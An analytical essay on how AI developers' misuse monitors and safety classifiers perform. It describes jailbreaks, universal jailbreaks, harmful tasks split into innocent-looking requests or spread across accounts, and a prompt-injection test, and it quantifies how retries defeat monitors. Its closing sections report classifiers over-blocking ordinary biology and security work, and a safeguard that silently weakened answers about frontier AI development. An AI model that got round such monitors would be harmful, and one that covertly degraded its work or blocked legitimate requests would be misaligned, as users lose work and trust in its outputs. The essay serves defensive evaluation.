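If someone attempts fraud ten times, a monitor that first catches them on the third attempt can still prevent the remaining seven. In a catastrophic campaign, a flag is useful only if it comes early enough to stop the attack. On Fable 5, Anthropic uses classifiers that block answers during a conversation and later analysis that looks for patterns of misuse. Only the classifiers can stop an attacker who needs a single answer, because the analysis happens after the answer has been given.

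Many campaigns need more than a few requests. Clymer and colleagues count something as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, which leaves time for later review. In one of their simulations, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless, and the risk takes three months to rise above the tolerated level. A developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within one month would be in time. The three-month figure depends on example inputs, though, and Clymer and colleagues warn that this kind of argument is hard to make where a few requests are enough to cause great harm.

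Pramod and colleagues tested whether monitors flag harm at the right moment. For each harmful transcript in their benchmark, they marked a "harm window", which opens when the AI agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the user's goal. In one transcript the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 is too late, because nobody can recall the data.

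On tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking parts, most of the monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of harmful transcripts while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. But monitors that judged the agent's actions placed their first flag inside the benchmark's window in only 33% to 50% of harmful transcripts. Almost all the shortfall came from flags that came too early, often on preparatory steps. The benchmark gives no credit for these because stopping an agent so early can disrupt legitimate work. That seems too strict for catastrophic misuse, where an early flag can still prevent the attack but a late one is as bad as a miss.

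The same distinction applies to monitors of AI agents' own actions. A company can accept more misses for small mistakes that it can find and reverse later than for a single action that nobody can undo.

### Retries and correlated misses

So far the miss rate has been the share of whole campaigns that a monitor misses. Tests usually measure something else, the share of single requests that it misses, and the two can be very different. If an attacker can try again after every block at no cost, and each try is independent, the chance of getting through at least once in *k* tries is

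1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ,

where *m* is now the miss rate for one try. A 5% miss rate becomes 64% over 20 tries.

Repeated attempts exposed the fraudster in the earlier example, but here they help the attacker. One flag is enough if it ends the campaign, but an attacker who can retry without penalty needs only one attempt to get through. To hold the campaign's miss rate to 0.1% over 1,000 such attempts, the company would need a miss rate of about one in a million on each attempt. A single-attempt figure, such as the 98.7% that OpenAI once reported without counting retries, is therefore a poor guide to catastrophic risk unless the company also limits retries.

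Bans limit repeated attempts by forcing the attacker to get a new account for each round. Clymer and colleagues suggest using two separate tests to measure how much this helps. In the main test, red teamers keep their accounts, but the evaluators add a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and that time sets the penalty.

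Testing a request only once can be misleading. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered each of 50 requests 100 times at an ordinary setting, without any special attack prompt. For about 42% of the requests, the attacker succeeded at least once. The paper concludes that safety guarantees should account for the cumulative chance of failure across repeated tries.

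The simple formula is only a first approximation because some requests get past a monitor much more easily than others. Suppose a monitor always misses the same 5% of harmful requests and always catches the rest. Its average miss rate is 5%, but repeating the same request 20 times doesn't change the result. Real systems fall somewhere between this case and full independence, so if the average miss rate is 5%, the chance that at least one of 20 tries gets through is at most 64%.

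In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how success grows with up to 1,000 tries at each of 159 harmful requests. They tested the refusals of two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, without a separate monitor. The share of requests still unanswered after *N* tries fell roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α depends on the attack and the model and is often below 1. When α is below 1, doubling the number of tries cuts that share by less than half. The share would fall much faster if every request had the same chance of success on each independent try.

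Their results also show how a company can underestimate the risk. In one case, a standard calculation from 100 tries per request predicted that 77% of the requests would succeed within 1,000 tries, but the true figure was 93%. The estimate was too low because the calculation treats any request that never succeeded in the first 100 tries as impossible. One attack method was also less successful than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the 15th, so a company that starts with whichever weakness looks worst on a single try may fix the wrong one first.

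A monitor should have an advantage against plans that need several answers from the model. Suppose an attacker can't complete any of five steps without the model's help and gets one try at each. If the monitor screens each step separately, with a 5% miss rate and independent misses, the chance of getting all five past it is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. A universal jailbreak removes this advantage. If the attacker has one technique that works on either all five steps or none, and it has a 5% chance of working, the chance of getting all five past the monitor is 5%.

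Here is how much the result varies for a monitor that misses 5% of single tries:

| What the attacker needs | Chance of getting past the monitor |
|---|---|
| One answer, one try | 5% |
| One answer, 20 independent tries | 64% |
| Five answers, one independent try each | 3 in 10 million |
| Five answers, 20 independent tries each | 11% |
| Five answers, one jailbreak that works on all or none | 5% |

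The highest chance in the table is about two million times the lowest, even though the single-try miss rate is the same throughout. Halving that rate to 2.5% would lower the 64% chance only to 40%, while ending the campaign at the first block would lower it to 5%. A company worried about catastrophic misuse may therefore gain more from limiting retries than from a somewhat better classifier.

Looking for universal jailbreaks may be even more valuable. Suppose misses on the five steps are independent for most attackers, but 1 attacker in 1,000 has a universal jailbreak. The average chance of success is then slightly over 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 times what independence alone would give. A second monitor helps less than it seems to if both were trained on similar examples, because they will tend to miss the same things.

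Aircraft designers face this problem too. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current US guidance, has a section on failures with a common cause. It also refers to a "no-single-failure requirement", under which no single fault may cause a catastrophe, however reliable the part is. By that standard, a set of safeguards that one jailbreak can defeat is badly designed, even if nobody has found the jailbreak yet.

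Anthropic has proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak scores higher if it works for many different harmful tasks, and lower if it needs skilled prompting and many retries. The lower score makes sense when each retry takes a person's time or risks a ban, but less so if an attacker can automate the retries.

### Harm that no single request reveals

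In some kinds of misuse, each request looks harmless and the harm is visible only across many of them. An influence operation may ask for hundreds of short political comments, any of which an ordinary user might write. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who used a model to get remote jobs under fake identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do. A lower threshold on single requests would mostly flag honest applicants, so the company has to score the account or the whole project instead.

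Anthropic faced this difficulty when it let Claude operate computers in October 2024. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the monitor that Anthropic built in response. A model first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens (word fragments), though the original can run to hundreds of thousands. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and references to typical interactions.

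Human reviewers start with the reports with worrying ratings. A reviewer who agrees that a report suggests misuse checks the interactions it cites and a random sample of others. The company can then warn or ban the user. Starting with these reports avoids having people read large amounts of unflagged traffic, which Sumers and colleagues consider impractical and a possible threat to privacy. The system can also find harms that nobody listed in advance. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions didn't mention.

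When staff compared summaries with the original interactions, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. These figures measure the quality of the summaries, not recall, because a monitor can summarise every interaction correctly and still miss the scheme they belong to. Apart from activity by known red teamers, the worst behaviour the system found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Review after the fact works well for that kind of harm, but it would work for a catastrophic campaign only if the campaign was slow.

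A large-scale intrusion can cause either kind of harm. In a campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets and divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic recognised the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. If the targets are ordinary businesses, the harm grows with each victim, and stopping the attackers after ten victims spares the other twenty. If one of the targets is a power grid, the AI company should treat the whole campaign as potentially catastrophic and set a lower tolerable miss rate.

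Scoring by account fails when attackers spread a project over many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that looks for connections between accounts. It gives each conversation a suspicion score and groups it with similar conversations from other users. When a group's accumulated suspicion is high enough, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. About 99% of traffic skips this second step, so most users notice almost no delay.

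The new monitor was tested on simulated traffic with hidden hacking campaigns. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns and flagged 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught 75% while flagging a similar share of harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, and both flagged about 1.5% of harmless conversations. The new monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier.

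Those results are encouraging for cumulative harm, but missing a third of campaigns is far worse than the 0.1% miss rate in the earlier example. Real traffic is also much harder to monitor. In the running example, harmless exchanges outnumber dangerous ones by 100,000 to 1, and Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

During two months of attacks by a red team that could see how the monitor worked, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of the same attack across accounts. Retries leave evidence, and a company that connects them can regain some of the advantage that retrying gives attackers. But Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a monitor can't combine strong protection with few false alarms if attackers can retry freely from accounts that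 nobody can connect and their requests look like those of ordinary users. To get both, the company would have to find a reliable way to link identities, make new accounts costly or control how people use the answers.

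## How few misses can current monitors achieve, and at what false positive rate?

Anthropic's classifiers let through about 1 in 20 of the automated attacks that would otherwise have worked, while adding less than one refusal per hundred ordinary conversations. Other researchers have found miss rates from under 1% to more than 90% in other monitors. None of these studies establishes the 0.1% miss rate per campaign required in the previous section's example, and showing a rate that low would take far more testing than any of them included.

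### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's design starts from a constitution, a written list of content that the classifiers should allow or forbid. For chemistry, the list allows explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had a language model write harmless and harmful conversations based on the list. They then translated and paraphrased the conversations, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the result. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other scores the model's answer after every token, so it can stop the answer partway.

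The first version was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000, and 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours. To count as a universal jailbreak, an attack had to get answers to all ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports met that standard, though nine got such answers to more than six questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a public product.

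The best-known figures come from a later version that covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues set its thresholds by the capping method described earlier. They tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on a set of ordinary multi-turn chats. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 automated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

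The 4.4% miss rate is for the model and its classifiers together. The model refused 14% of the prompts without the classifiers, so the classifiers missed about 5% (4.4 divided by 86) of the attacks that the model would have answered. Sharma and colleagues measured the rise in refusals on 5,000 conversations, where it amounted to 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of weapons, the false positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%, so wider coverage probably causes more false alarms.

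### How a cascade improves the trade-off

A cascade runs a monitor that needs little compute on everything, and a better one that needs more compute only on what the first flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Anthropic published in January 2026, and the classifiers on Fable 5 build on this design. The first stage is a probe, which adds almost no compute because it reuses activations the model already produces. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a small language model that reads the request and the answer together. The final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores.

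In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

The invented monitor from the first section shows why this helps. At threshold 7 it has 99.9% recall but a 1% false positive rate, so blocking everything it flags would mean 100,000 false alarms a day. Suppose the company instead passes those flags to a second monitor, which catches 99% of the dangerous exchanges it sees and flags 1% of the harmless ones. The cascade then has

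recall = 99.9% × 99% ≈ 98.9%

false positive rate = 1% × 1% = 0.01%.

To reach a 0.01% false positive rate by itself, the first monitor would need threshold 9, where its recall is only 90%. The cascade cuts misses from ten a day to about one, with the same 1,000 false alarms. A false alarm at the first stage now uses a little computing time instead of annoying a user. The company can also use a much better second monitor, because it runs on only 1% of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the real system adds about 1% to computation.

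The same multiplication lowers recall, as in the Claude Code monitor. If the first stage catches 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 94%. The remedy is to make the first stage very sensitive. In an earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a slightly different arrangement, which Google DeepMind uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe has two thresholds. The system passes requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Because the probe can flag a request on its own, this cascade can catch attacks that the language model would have missed. The cascade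 sent about 8% of requests to the language model and made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

Averaging two monitors' scores, as Anthropic does, helps most when the monitors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and that the probe and classifier together let through the fewest attacks.

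### How much better is the second generation?

In more than 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, Anthropic's red team found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability in the final system, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The older design had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the red team would find 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. So the final system is probably more robust, but the red-team counts are too small to confirm this.

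The new system refuses about a third less real traffic than the older design. Cunningham and colleagues built a version of the older design for comparison, and it refused 0.073% of real traffic, against 0.05% for the new system. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, but that figure compares 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, and the two systems had different thresholds and different lists of forbidden topics. The reduction in computing is much more certain, since the new system's computing overhead is 3.5% of the older design's.

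### What other tests have found

Anthropic ran most of these tests on its own system, but the French safety centre CeSIA compared publicly available products in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025). It used a benchmark called BELLS to test specialised filters and general language models, asking the language models only whether a prompt was harmful. GPT-4, an older model, caught about 87% each of plain harmful prompts and jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 1.5%. Several filters did far worse. On plain requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, two caught nothing, a third caught 20% and a fourth 63%. The fifth, NeMo, caught all of them, but it runs on a general model (GPT-3.5) and flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

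Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting misuse depends more on general ability than on specialised design. That is a fair reading of their results, but it isn't a reason to avoid training a monitor for the job, because Constitutional Classifiers, which CeSIA could not obtain for testing, are general models with extra training.

The general models' miss rates also varied by type of harm. All six caught every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, but only 70% to 80% of direct requests for disinformation. This pattern suits a company that worries most about catastrophe. But real attackers rarely ask so directly, and each category had only about 30 prompts.

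Pramod and colleagues, whose 17 monitor configurations caught most harmful transcripts but often flagged them at the wrong moment, also tested prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction reaches an agent through a tool, such as an email it opens. In this test, what the monitor was asked to judge mattered more than which model it used. A monitor that judged the agent's actions caught 99.7% of harmful transcripts with at most 10% false positives, and first flagged them in time in 95% of cases. The same model did no better than chance when it judged the intent of the tasks. Its lowest possible false positive rate was 63%, because the harmless transcripts contained the same malicious instruction, except that the agent had ignored it.

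Monitors that read a model's internal activity have a different weakness. They are supposed to notice harm even when the model is about to answer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this in October 2026 with 15 open models and 38 ways of reading their activations. To make the comparison fair, they set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%. On reworded harmful prompts, the median results were:

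| Method | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard (an existing method), reading activations at the end of the user's request | 23% |
| Latent Guard, reading activations just before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier | 40% |

Most of the 44% may not be a real gain over the model's own refusals. Mishra and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which overlooks refusals worded differently. When they had 135 supposed answers to harmful prompts checked, only 13 gave harmful help. Much of what the monitor added was therefore more accurate detection of the model's decision to refuse, which doesn't help when the model decides to comply.

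This shows that a probe isn't automatically a good second check. Mishra and colleagues' monitors had scored almost perfectly on prompts that resembled their training data. The finding doesn't refute Anthropic's results, because Anthropic's probe reads the answer as well as the request, and its developers trained it on the data they use for full classifiers, while Mishra and colleagues used at most 2,000 examples of each kind.

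In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured recall on the harmful requests that the model answered, because a miss does harm only if the model then answers. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three wordings with the same intent. Gemma 4, an open Google model, answered 12 of them in one wording and 340 in another. Seven monitors, each set to a 1% false positive rate, caught between 4% and 55% of those 340, and each caught a larger share of the requests that the model refused.

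Even at a 10% false positive rate, the text filters missed more than a third of the requests that the model answered only after they were reworded. At a 1% false positive rate, all seven monitors combined missed 184 of 344 such requests, more than the 153 that the best monitor missed alone. The monitors tend to miss the same requests, so each extra one takes up part of the 1% false positive allowance but catches few additional requests.

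Retraining worked better. Karne retrained one filter on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, which raised its recall on requests that the model answers from 24% to 89%. But the retrained filter also flagged 9% of harmless prompts that contain an alarming word, up from 0.4%.

Evidence on open filters for biology is limited. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a blog post by the biology software company LatchBio, tested six of them on 33 tasks with a concealed threat and 40 legitimate tasks. The best, Llama Guard 4, caught 76% of the threats but refused 55% of the legitimate tasks. With so few tasks, even the difference between those two rates could be due to chance. LatchBio also wrote the tasks itself, and most of the filters are general content moderators not designed to analyse DNA sequences.

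The result fits with *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), the larger benchmark that supplied the tasks. Nearly every commercial model configuration it tested refused routine research more often than the disguised threats. A monitor that does this is worse than one that flags requests at random. But both sources test hard, deliberately disguised cases, so neither gives a miss rate for biological misuse in general.

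### Why the figures can't be ranked

Here are the main results side by side:

| Source | What counts as one case | Harmful cases | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | One prompt, judged by whether the model gave harmful help | Automated jailbreaks | 4.4% | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Mariaccia and colleagues (GPT-4) | One prompt | Plain requests and jailbreaks | 13% | 1.5% |
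| Pramod and colleagues (most monitors) | One agent transcript | Tasks split into parts | 4–22% | Up to 10% |
| Mishra and colleagues (best position) | One prompt | Reworded requests | 56% | About 4.5% |
| Karne (seven monitors) | One prompt that the model answers | Reworded requests | 45–96% | 1% |

The table mixes easy attacks with hard ones, and its rows measure different things, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's classifiers are ten times better than the monitors in the last two rows.

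The choice of test set alone can change a miss rate greatly, so someone could report a low rate by choosing a favourable test. Kramár and colleagues ran one probe, at one threshold, on several kinds of cyberattack request. It missed 2.4% of a set of known jailbreaks, 8.6% of plain requests, 26% of conversations that turned malicious gradually, and 42% of requests that another model had rewritten. A different probe missed 10% of plain requests and 88% of requests inside very long prompts.

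False positive rates vary in the same way. The first of those probes flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. A monitor can therefore have a low average rate over all traffic but a high rate for the specialists whose work looks most suspicious.

The unit used to count misses matters just as much. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack its classifiers for a week. The 339 participants who got past at least one question held more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got detailed answers to all eight questions, a success rate of 1.2% per participant or about 1 in 75,000 per chat. The miss rate per campaign is what matters for catastrophic harm, and only the per-participant figure resembles it.

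Reported attack success rates also depend on the grader that decides whether each attack succeeded, which in large tests is usually another language model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated grader against human judgments and found that it had overlooked 21 of 61 successful attacks in biology. If a grader that overlooked the same share reported a success rate of 4.4%, the true rate would be about 6.7%. Graders also score some attacks too highly. Sharma and colleagues found that some of their red team's highest scores went to long, rambling answers that would have been little use to an attacker.

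Base rates affect how a company should read a false positive rate. At 10 million exchanges a day, flagging even 0.05% produces 5,000 flags, and most of the results in the table describe thresholds that no large service could use for blocking. Base rates also explain why Kramár and colleagues, when setting thresholds, gave the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. The weights apply to rates, and harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, so if 1 request in 100,000 is an attack, one miss counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms.

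### How much testing a low miss rate needs

Suppose a monitor catches every attack in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, and the size of the test limits how far above. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all of *n* independent attacks is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

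The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

| Miss rate to support | Attacks needed with no misses | Attacks needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 47 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

So when the general models in BELLS caught all of about 30 requests about weapons of mass destruction, the result supported a miss rate below 10%, but no tighter limit. The same rule applies to any error rate. For example, the grader in *AI Security Leaderboard* made no false positives on 19 biology cases, and the paper's upper limit for its false positive rate is 16.8%, close to 3/19. When a monitor misses nothing, setting a limit on its miss rate with 95% confidence takes about three times as many examples as the guarantee of Schirmer and colleagues, which holds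 only on average.

These numbers are manageable for fraud or spam. A company can collect 300 real examples, and it needs only a few dozen if it can tolerate a 10% miss rate.

The 3,000 attacks needed for catastrophic misuse have to be independent. Anthropic generated 10,000 attacks automatically, but they all targeted the same ten questions and combined a limited stock of techniques. If a test consists of 30 techniques with 100 variants each, and all the variants of a technique succeed or fail together, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the bound on the miss rate is 10% instead of 0.1%.

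The company also needs the miss rate for whole campaigns, which take much longer to simulate than single prompts. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's newest system took 30 hours to find. If 30 hours counts as one serious campaign, the 1,736 hours of red-teaming amount to about 58 campaigns. None produced a universal jailbreak, which supports a miss rate for universal jailbreaks below roughly 5%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% would take 90,000 hours, or about 45 years of full-time work for one person. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take a thousand times longer than that.

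### Attackers who adapt

Even 90,000 hours would not be enough if the attackers changed their methods afterwards. The 3/*n* bound, like Schirmer and colleagues' guarantee, covers only attacks like those in the test, and real attackers study what the monitor blocks and try something else. They can also share what works, so one discovery can let many attacks succeed that would otherwise have failed.

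During the first five days of Anthropic's public demo, nobody got past all eight questions. On the sixth and seventh days four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the test had stopped on the fifth day, the company would have counted no complete successes in, at most, hundreds of thousands of chats, and the 3/*n* rule would have given it a reassuring but badly wrong answer. Similarly, participants in the paid programme for the earlier cascade found no jailbreak that answered every question in nearly full detail, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

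A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each flaw they report, addresses part of this problem because it rewards people for adapting their attacks. Participants look for the attack that works best, whereas a benchmark estimates how often typical attacks succeed. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the prototype's programme and $55,000 to the four winners of the demo. It then offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an updated version, as announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

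Bounties also reveal faults that a test of the classifier alone would miss. One participant in the first programme seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the result came from an error in how Anthropic had deployed the system, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Bounties also show how long it takes to break the system, which is an input to the delay model of Clymer and colleagues.

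A bounty still can't be used to measure the miss rate. The demo made attacks easier than they would normally be, because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week, as it could in normal operation. A real attacker might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Bounties can also make the system look safer than it is. Participants in the first programme could collect their reward for answers with half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for more harmful ones, and a state or well-funded group with a working jailbreak has no reason to sell it for $25,000.

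## What do false alarms cost, and how can the cost be reduced?

The earlier examples put the cost of a false alarm at one dollar. In practice, a false alarm can cause a few seconds of irritation or a week of lost work, depending on whom the monitor stops and what the company does next. When misses are far worse than false alarms, the break-even probability is almost proportional to the cost of a false alarm, so a company that underestimates that cost a hundredfold will set its threshold about a hundred times too low.

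### Blocked work

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set a very cautious threshold that blocked almost all biology queries. People who asked about their symptoms or lab results got a weaker model, as did students and clinicians. Anthropic chose this because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It conceded in the launch announcement, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash*, that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

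The August update fixed most of that, but it helped professional biologists much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. That month Anthropic was offering scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, but it told those in biology and chemistry that they would still be limited to Opus-class models.

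Anthropic doesn't count a blocked virology question from a vaccine researcher as a false positive, because it uses the term only for requests outside the scope of what it intends to block. Under a broader definition, which covers any harmless request that a monitor flags, the researcher's question is a false positive. A company that reports fewer false positives under the narrower definition may still be blocking just as many harmless questions from researchers like this one, who lose the most from false alarms.

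OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* reproduces a Reddit complaint from a user doing software security research, who said every question went to the weaker model. One post can't show how often this happened, but Anthropic later loosened the safeguard. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that Fable 5.1 could look for software vulnerabilities and that Claude Code users should see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Fable 5.1 still redirects penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) and exploit writing.

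A single flag can also affect more than one request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, once a flag moves a conversation from Opus 5 or 5.5 to a weaker model, the conversation stays there until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also read files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user didn't type can trigger them.

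False alarms disrupt automated work more, because nobody is there to rephrase the request. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a related problem for independent testers. Claude Code recorded each switch to the weaker model in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

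### How an average hides the damage

Suppose that 1% of a company's users work in biology and send 1% of its harmless requests. A classifier fires on half of their requests and on 1 in 1,000 of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is

1% × 50% + 99% × 0.1% ≈ 0.6%.

Biologists get 83% of the false alarms, so the burden is less tolerable than it looks. If blocks are independent, a biologist has about a 0.1% chance of finishing a ten-request task without being blocked, compared with 99% for anyone else. Blocks probably cluster by topic, in which case some biologists will hardly notice the classifier and others will find the model useless.

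The average can also lead the company to fix the wrong problem. Eliminating every false alarm among the other 99% of users would lower the overall rate only from 0.6% to 0.5%. A company that caps its overall false positive rate at 1% could block every biology request and still meet the cap, as long as it flagged nobody else. Separate caps for each profession would prevent this.

A small anonymous test, seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, found a very uneven pattern of false alarms. It gave Fable 5, through Claude Code, the first 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120.

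| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall block rate was 36%, but that number mostly reflects the choice of subjects. If 1% of traffic resembled the biology questions and the rest resembled the mathematics, philosophy and econometrics questions, the same results would give an average block rate of about 1%.

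With 15 questions per subject, only large differences mean much. The biology result supports, with 95% confidence, a true block rate above 82% on similar questions. seconds0 emphasizes that biology did worse than virology, but a gap of four questions could be chance. The clean result for computer security doesn't contradict the Reddit complaint, because exam questions about security are unlike a request to examine real code. The test also predates the August update.

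A low average can also hide a large effect on a few users in other safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi's review of the model's system card (its published safety documentation), quotes Anthropic's estimate that one safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly 30% of it. They probably send more than average, so the true share is likely lower, but still far above 0.03%.

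### Reviewers' time

If people check the flags, each false alarm also takes up their time. The invented monitor from the earlier sections produces about 10,000 flags a day at threshold 8. At five minutes each, checking them takes more than 800 hours a day, or over 100 full-time reviewers. At 60 dollars an hour, each review costs 5 dollars. Only 1 flag in 100 is real, so the company pays about 500 dollars for each dangerous exchange it finds. That is about as much as a 500-dollar fraud would cost its victim, but trivial compared with the cost of a catastrophe.

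Fatigue is harder to price. A reviewer who has dismissed 99 flags in a row may dismiss the hundredth without reading it properly, much as many of Claude Code's users seem to have approved the agent's requests by reflex. Suppose that reviewers recognise 95% of the real cases when they get 1,000 flags a day, but only 80% when they get 10,000. The recall of the monitor and reviewers together is then

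threshold 9: 90% × 95% = 85.5%

threshold 8: 99% × 80% = 79.2%.

Lowering the threshold would make the whole system miss more unless reviewers still recognise at least 86% of real cases under the heavier load. A company can measure this by adding known dangerous cases to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch. If they catch too few, it can add an automated second stage to filter the flags, so that reviewers see fewer of them and a larger share are real.

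Appeals and applications for exemptions also need staff to review them. In its programme for security professionals, Anthropic aims to complete reviews for one kind of access within two weeks, but they currently take longer because demand is high.

### Lost users, wrongful bans and lost trust

A user who gives up on a guarded model can switch to one with weaker safeguards. If a harmless user leaves, the company loses a customer. If a dangerous user leaves, the company also loses the chance to notice a pattern across many requests, and it has prevented harm only to the extent that the other model is less capable. The complaints about Fable 5 show that people were annoyed, but not that they left, and a fallback gives them less reason to leave than a refusal does.

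A wrongful ban harms a user far more than a wrongly blocked answer does, because the user loses everything they would have used the account for. A mistaken report to the police could do even more harm. If only 1% of flags are correct and each comes from a different account, a company that banned every flagged account would ban about 99 harmless users for each dangerous one. Few companies would accept that, so acting against an account requires much stronger evidence than blocking an answer.

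Loss of trust is the least obvious harm from false alarms, since it can extend to people the monitor never flagged. A paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed that the model would quietly weaken its answers when it detected work on developing frontier AI models (Fortune, 2026). This safeguard was estimated to affect 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers and developers objected within hours, because a user could get a deliberately worse answer and never know.

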